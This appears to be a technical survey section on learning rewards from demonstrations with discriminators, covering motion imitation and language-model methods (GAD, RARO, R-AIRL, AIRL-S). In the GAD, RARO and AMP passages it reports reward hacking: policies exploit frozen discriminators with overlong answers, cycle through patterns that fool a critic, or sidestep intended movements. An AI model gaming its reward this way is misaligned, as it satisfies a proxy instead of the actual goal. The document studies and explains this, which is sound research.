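Most of these studies used five runs, but a method that works in only 70% of runs has a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. Transfer results also vary by chance with both the run that learns the reward and the run that trains the new policy. Gleave and colleagues' nine seeds cover only the policy training. AIRL can succeed in some versions of a maze and fail in others, so a convincing test would need many independently learned rewards, each used to train several new policies.

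## 2021 to 2026: Discriminators as rewards for robots and language models

In the maze and ant experiments, researchers know the true reward, hide it from the learner and use it for scoring. No such reward formula exists for a natural walk or a well-written answer. Examples of both are plentiful, so engineers can train a discriminator on them and use its output as a reward. Many engineers want only the policy and discard the discriminator afterwards. Since 2025, some researchers working on language models have also kept the discriminator and reused it.

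### A reward for natural movement

A reward for natural movement is harder to write than a reward for reaching a target. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) learns this style reward from motion-capture clips. Its adversarial motion prior is a discriminator D(s,s′) that separates state transitions in the clips from those of a simulated character. Like GAIfO, it needs no recorded actions. The policy's reward is the average of the style reward and a hand-written task reward.

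The discriminator's inputs describe the body's pose and velocity, and nothing about the task. Training pushes D towards 1 on the clips and −1 on the character's own transitions by minimising the squared error. The style reward is

r_S = max[0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²],

which is 1 at D = 1, 0.75 at D = 0 and 0 at D = −1. If a transition has frequency p in the clips and q in the character's movement, the best D is (p − q)/(p + q). A character that matched the clips exactly would therefore earn 0.75 for every transition, so this reward becomes flat in the same way as GAIL's. It is also never negative. Since most of the tasks end when anything but a foot touches the ground, it favours staying upright whatever the style.

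In one task, a humanoid character had to move in a given direction at a speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. With 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running clips, its return was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. It walked at low speeds and ran at high ones, although nobody had labelled the clips or told it when to switch. With only walking clips the return was 0.46, and with only running clips it was 0.63. In another task, the character learned to walk up to a target and punch it from clips that each showed only walking or only punching.

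Peng and colleagues also trained characters to copy single clips without a task reward. A hand-designed reward for tracking the recorded motion gave a smaller pose error than the adversarial reward on 18 of 20 movements, which agrees with Al-Hafez and colleagues' later comparison on a simulated humanoid robot. The adversarial reward also let characters avoid the intended movement. A character that was meant to do a front flip learned to shuffle forwards without falling. When the researchers removed velocities from the discriminator's inputs, a character that was meant to roll could end up holding a fixed pose on the ground. Two consecutive poses should in principle reveal the speed, but the discriminator evidently made too little use of them.

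Training also needed a penalty on steep changes in D near the real data. Without it, performance fluctuated widely and the final movements had visible flaws.

Peng and colleagues trained a new motion prior for every policy. They suggest that one prior could serve several tasks because its inputs do not include the task, but they did not test this. They also note that each prior learns from the movements of a character practising one task, which may make it specific to that task. All their characters were simulated, but they expect natural movement to matter for physical robots too, because it tends to be safe and energy-efficient.

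### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. The model is the policy, and texts by people or a stronger model are the demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train on such texts, is behavioural cloning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language.

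These dynamics are deterministic and known, which removes several earlier difficulties. The simple maximum entropy formula is exact because no outcome depends on chance. Multiplying the model's token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text, which the discriminators of GAN-GCL and AIRL require. Training also needs no simulator.

Engineers usually start from a trained model and penalise the policy for moving away from it, instead of rewarding entropy. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give the best policy under such a penalty of weight β:

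π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and π_ref the starting model. If the expert follows this formula, we can solve for its reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π_E(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so unlimited demonstrations and a known β determine the reward of every complete answer up to one constant per prompt.

Because of shaping, that reward can be divided among the tokens in more than one way. For example, adding 5 to the reward for "Good" and subtracting 5 from the reward for the next token doesn't change any answer's total.

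For language models, AIRL's state-only restriction does not determine how to separate the reward from the shaping term. The state is the text so far, which includes every token already chosen, so a state-only reward can express anything that a reward on states and actions can. AIRL's decomposability condition also fails, because each partial text has exactly one predecessor. Only alternatives for the same next token are linked, so one number remains undetermined for every partial text.

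This ambiguity does little harm for language models, because appending a token works the same way in every task. Models that use tools or talk to people are an exception, because they cannot predict the replies. For a language model, transfer usually means new prompts or a new model to train, and the danger is that the network will score unfamiliar text incorrectly.

A reward can also be extracted from a language model without a discriminator. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a non-adversarial form of IRL, and therefore implies a reward for every token. They extract this reward from the fine-tuned model, measure it relative to a baseline, and use it for further reinforcement learning. On instruction-following benchmarks, they report better results than with supervised fine-tuning alone.

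### Distilling a model from its answers alone

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the teacher is a commercial model, the student's developers can usually see its text but not its token probabilities. They can fine-tune the student on that text, but this doesn't train it on its own answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a discriminator to provide feedback on the student's answers, a method called generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

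The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each complete answer a score, D(y). For each prompt it compares a teacher's answer y_t with a student's answer y_s, and training minimises

−log σ(D(y_t) − D(y_s)),

where σ is the logistic function. The score that minimises this loss is log[p(y)/q(y)] plus a constant for each prompt, where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities of the answer. This is the log-odds of an ordinary discriminator, learned from pairs.

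The student then maximises its score with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The unknown constant for each prompt cancels in that comparison.

Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and took 200,000 prompts from real conversations. GPT-4o graded the students on 500 held-out prompts, on which the teacher scored 51.7.

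| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD's gains over fine-tuning were small but appeared for every student, and it also did better on three other sets of prompts. In almost every pairing, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time. The largest student scored slightly above its teacher, so the grade does not measure only how well a student imitates its teacher.

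Chi and colleagues start by fine-tuning the student for one pass through the data while training the discriminator on the student's answers. Without this early discriminator training, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below its score with plain fine-tuning.

One of their experiments comes close to testing whether the reward can be reused. They trained a discriminator against a fine-tuned student, froze the discriminator, and then trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far too long to fit the teacher's style. When the discriminator kept training, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps. But they chose each final model partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so the scores in the table alone cannot rule out drift in length.

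A frozen discriminator could have worked in theory. Its ideal score is log(p/q), where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the fine-tuned student's. The formula from Cai and colleagues then gives back the teacher's distribution when that student is π_ref and β = 1. So either the penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak, or the scores were wrong for answers unlike those in the discriminator's training data. In either case, training would favor ever longer text if length happened to raise the score.

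GAD returns only the student and makes no further use of the discriminator. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a competing method that uses fewer resources and no extra model, argues that GAD is severely unstable and needs too much memory. The claim of instability conflicts with the stable runs that Chi and colleagues report. Work on the adversarial approach has continued, for example in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

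### A critic that compares answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers often train them with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer, but no such program exists for a poem or an essay. Many expert datasets also contain the answers without the reasoning. The likelihood of an expert's answer is then a sum over every chain that could have led to it, which nobody can compute. A reward on the answer alone avoids that sum, because the model can try different chains and keep those that score well.

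RARO, a method by Cai and colleagues, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic receives an expert's answer and a policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematical tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it should choose only when its probability of being correct is above 55%. The policy receives 1 when the critic picks its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

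If the critic had no tie option, its choices would be random once the policy matched the expert, and the policy's reward would become noise. After 150 steps, the critic chose the tie option about 70% of the time.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown (combining four given numbers to make 24), DeepMath (general mathematics problems) and writing poems from a prompt. The first two rows show accuracy, and the last row shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original.

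| Task and model size | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

The policy learned to exploit the critic when Cai and colleagues removed the buffer of the policy's past answers, which normally supplies half of the critic's training pairs. The policy then cycled through patterns that fooled the critic for a while, returning to old ones after the critic had forgotten them. The critic's own reward began to swing after about 300 steps, and eventually it rated every pair a tie, which gave the policy no signal to learn from. On DeepMath with the smallest model, removing the buffer lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level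 of fine-tuning.

Old samples can distort the learned reward, as the replay-buffer calculation for AIRL showed. This is a problem for an engineer who wants to extract the reward, but it matters little for RARO, which aims to train a good policy. Even with the buffer, the rewards oscillated on the poetry task.

After training, the critic can also be used to choose among several of the policy's answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per question, this raised the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. Cai and colleagues reused the critic only on the same task with the same policy, and did not train a new policy on it. They report that critics from different points in training may select very different answers, whereas AIRL aims for a fixed reward.

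### Rewards for single reasoning steps

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, a method intended to learn a reward that remains useful after training. R-AIRL uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its reward is AIRL's log-odds, but its discriminator is a plain token classifier that does not contain the policy's probabilities.

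A discriminator that separates expert text from the model's text can succeed by recognising the expert's style, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues therefore included both styles in both classes. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions into which the researchers inserted errors. The classes also still differ when the model writes like the expert, so the discriminator's output need not become the same for every solution.

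As a tradeoff, R-AIRL no longer matches the expert's distribution, and its theory differs from AIRL's. On questions with a single correct answer, comparing final answers also works much like using a verifier, although the method needs no data beyond the demonstrations.

The R-AIRL experiments tested three versions of the reward, given on the last token only, on every fifteenth token, or on every token. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the best of the three versions beat fine-tuning, though choosing the best of three gives R-AIRL an advantage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 85.8% accuracy with the last-token reward, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning and only 38.4% with a reward on every token. A policy that exploits errors in the token scores could cause such a drop, as could unstable training, and the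 accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish them.

Fanconi and colleagues then reused the reward to choose among 16 solutions, which raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. They report that the reward also transferred to other tasks and models in most settings, and that its accuracy in locating the step where a solution went wrong was as high as 86.1%.

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the 2017 method. Each action is a whole reasoning step, and the state is the question with the steps before it. The discriminator has AIRL's formula, including the policy's probability of the step. But the demonstrations come from the model itself. A verifier checks its answers, and the correct solutions go into a buffer and are used as the expert demonstrations.

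This choice gives the reward a clear meaning. If the buffer contains the current model's correct solutions, an ideal discriminator's log-odds for a partial solution are, by Bayes' rule,

log[ P(correct | steps so far) / P(correct) ].

Suppose the model solves a question 25% of the time. A first step that raises this to 50% gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and one that lowers it to 10% gets about −0.92. The discriminator has learned how promising each step is from labels on final answers alone. The verifier supplied the goal, so the discriminator has not inferred anyone's goals.

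Jin and colleagues train the policy on an equal mixture of this reward and the verifier's. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the mixture reached 80.2%, compared with 79.4% for the discriminator's reward alone and 76.6% for the verifier's alone. They suggest that too much weight on the discriminator favours steps that look plausible locally but do not lead to a correct answer, though they did not measure this exploitation directly.

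After training, they kept the reward and used it to guide searches by other models. One was a weaker model built on Mistral, a different family from the Qwen model that had produced the training data. Using the reward to choose among 64 of the Mistral model's solutions raised accuracy on MATH500 from 28.6% to 46.6%. The best of three other reward models, including two trained on step-by-step labels, reached 44.2%. On AMC, another competition set, the reward's lead over that reward model was 1.1 points, about one question out of 83.

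### Choosing answers and training on the reward

Using a reward to choose among finished answers tests it much less severely than training on it. If a model writes 16 answers and the one with the highest reward is selected, no answer can become more than 16 times as likely. An absurd answer that the model writes once in a billion attempts therefore stays very rare, even if it gets the highest reward. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make that answer the usual one, unless a strong penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

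The gains from selection in RARO, R-AIRL and AIRL-S therefore do not show that their rewards could train a new policy, which AIRL's reward failed to do in Gleave and colleagues' maze. A comparable test for language models would freeze the finished reward and train a fresh model on it, preferably from another family and on new tasks. The closest adversarial experiment is GAD's, in which the student learned to exploit a frozen discriminator within a few hundred steps.
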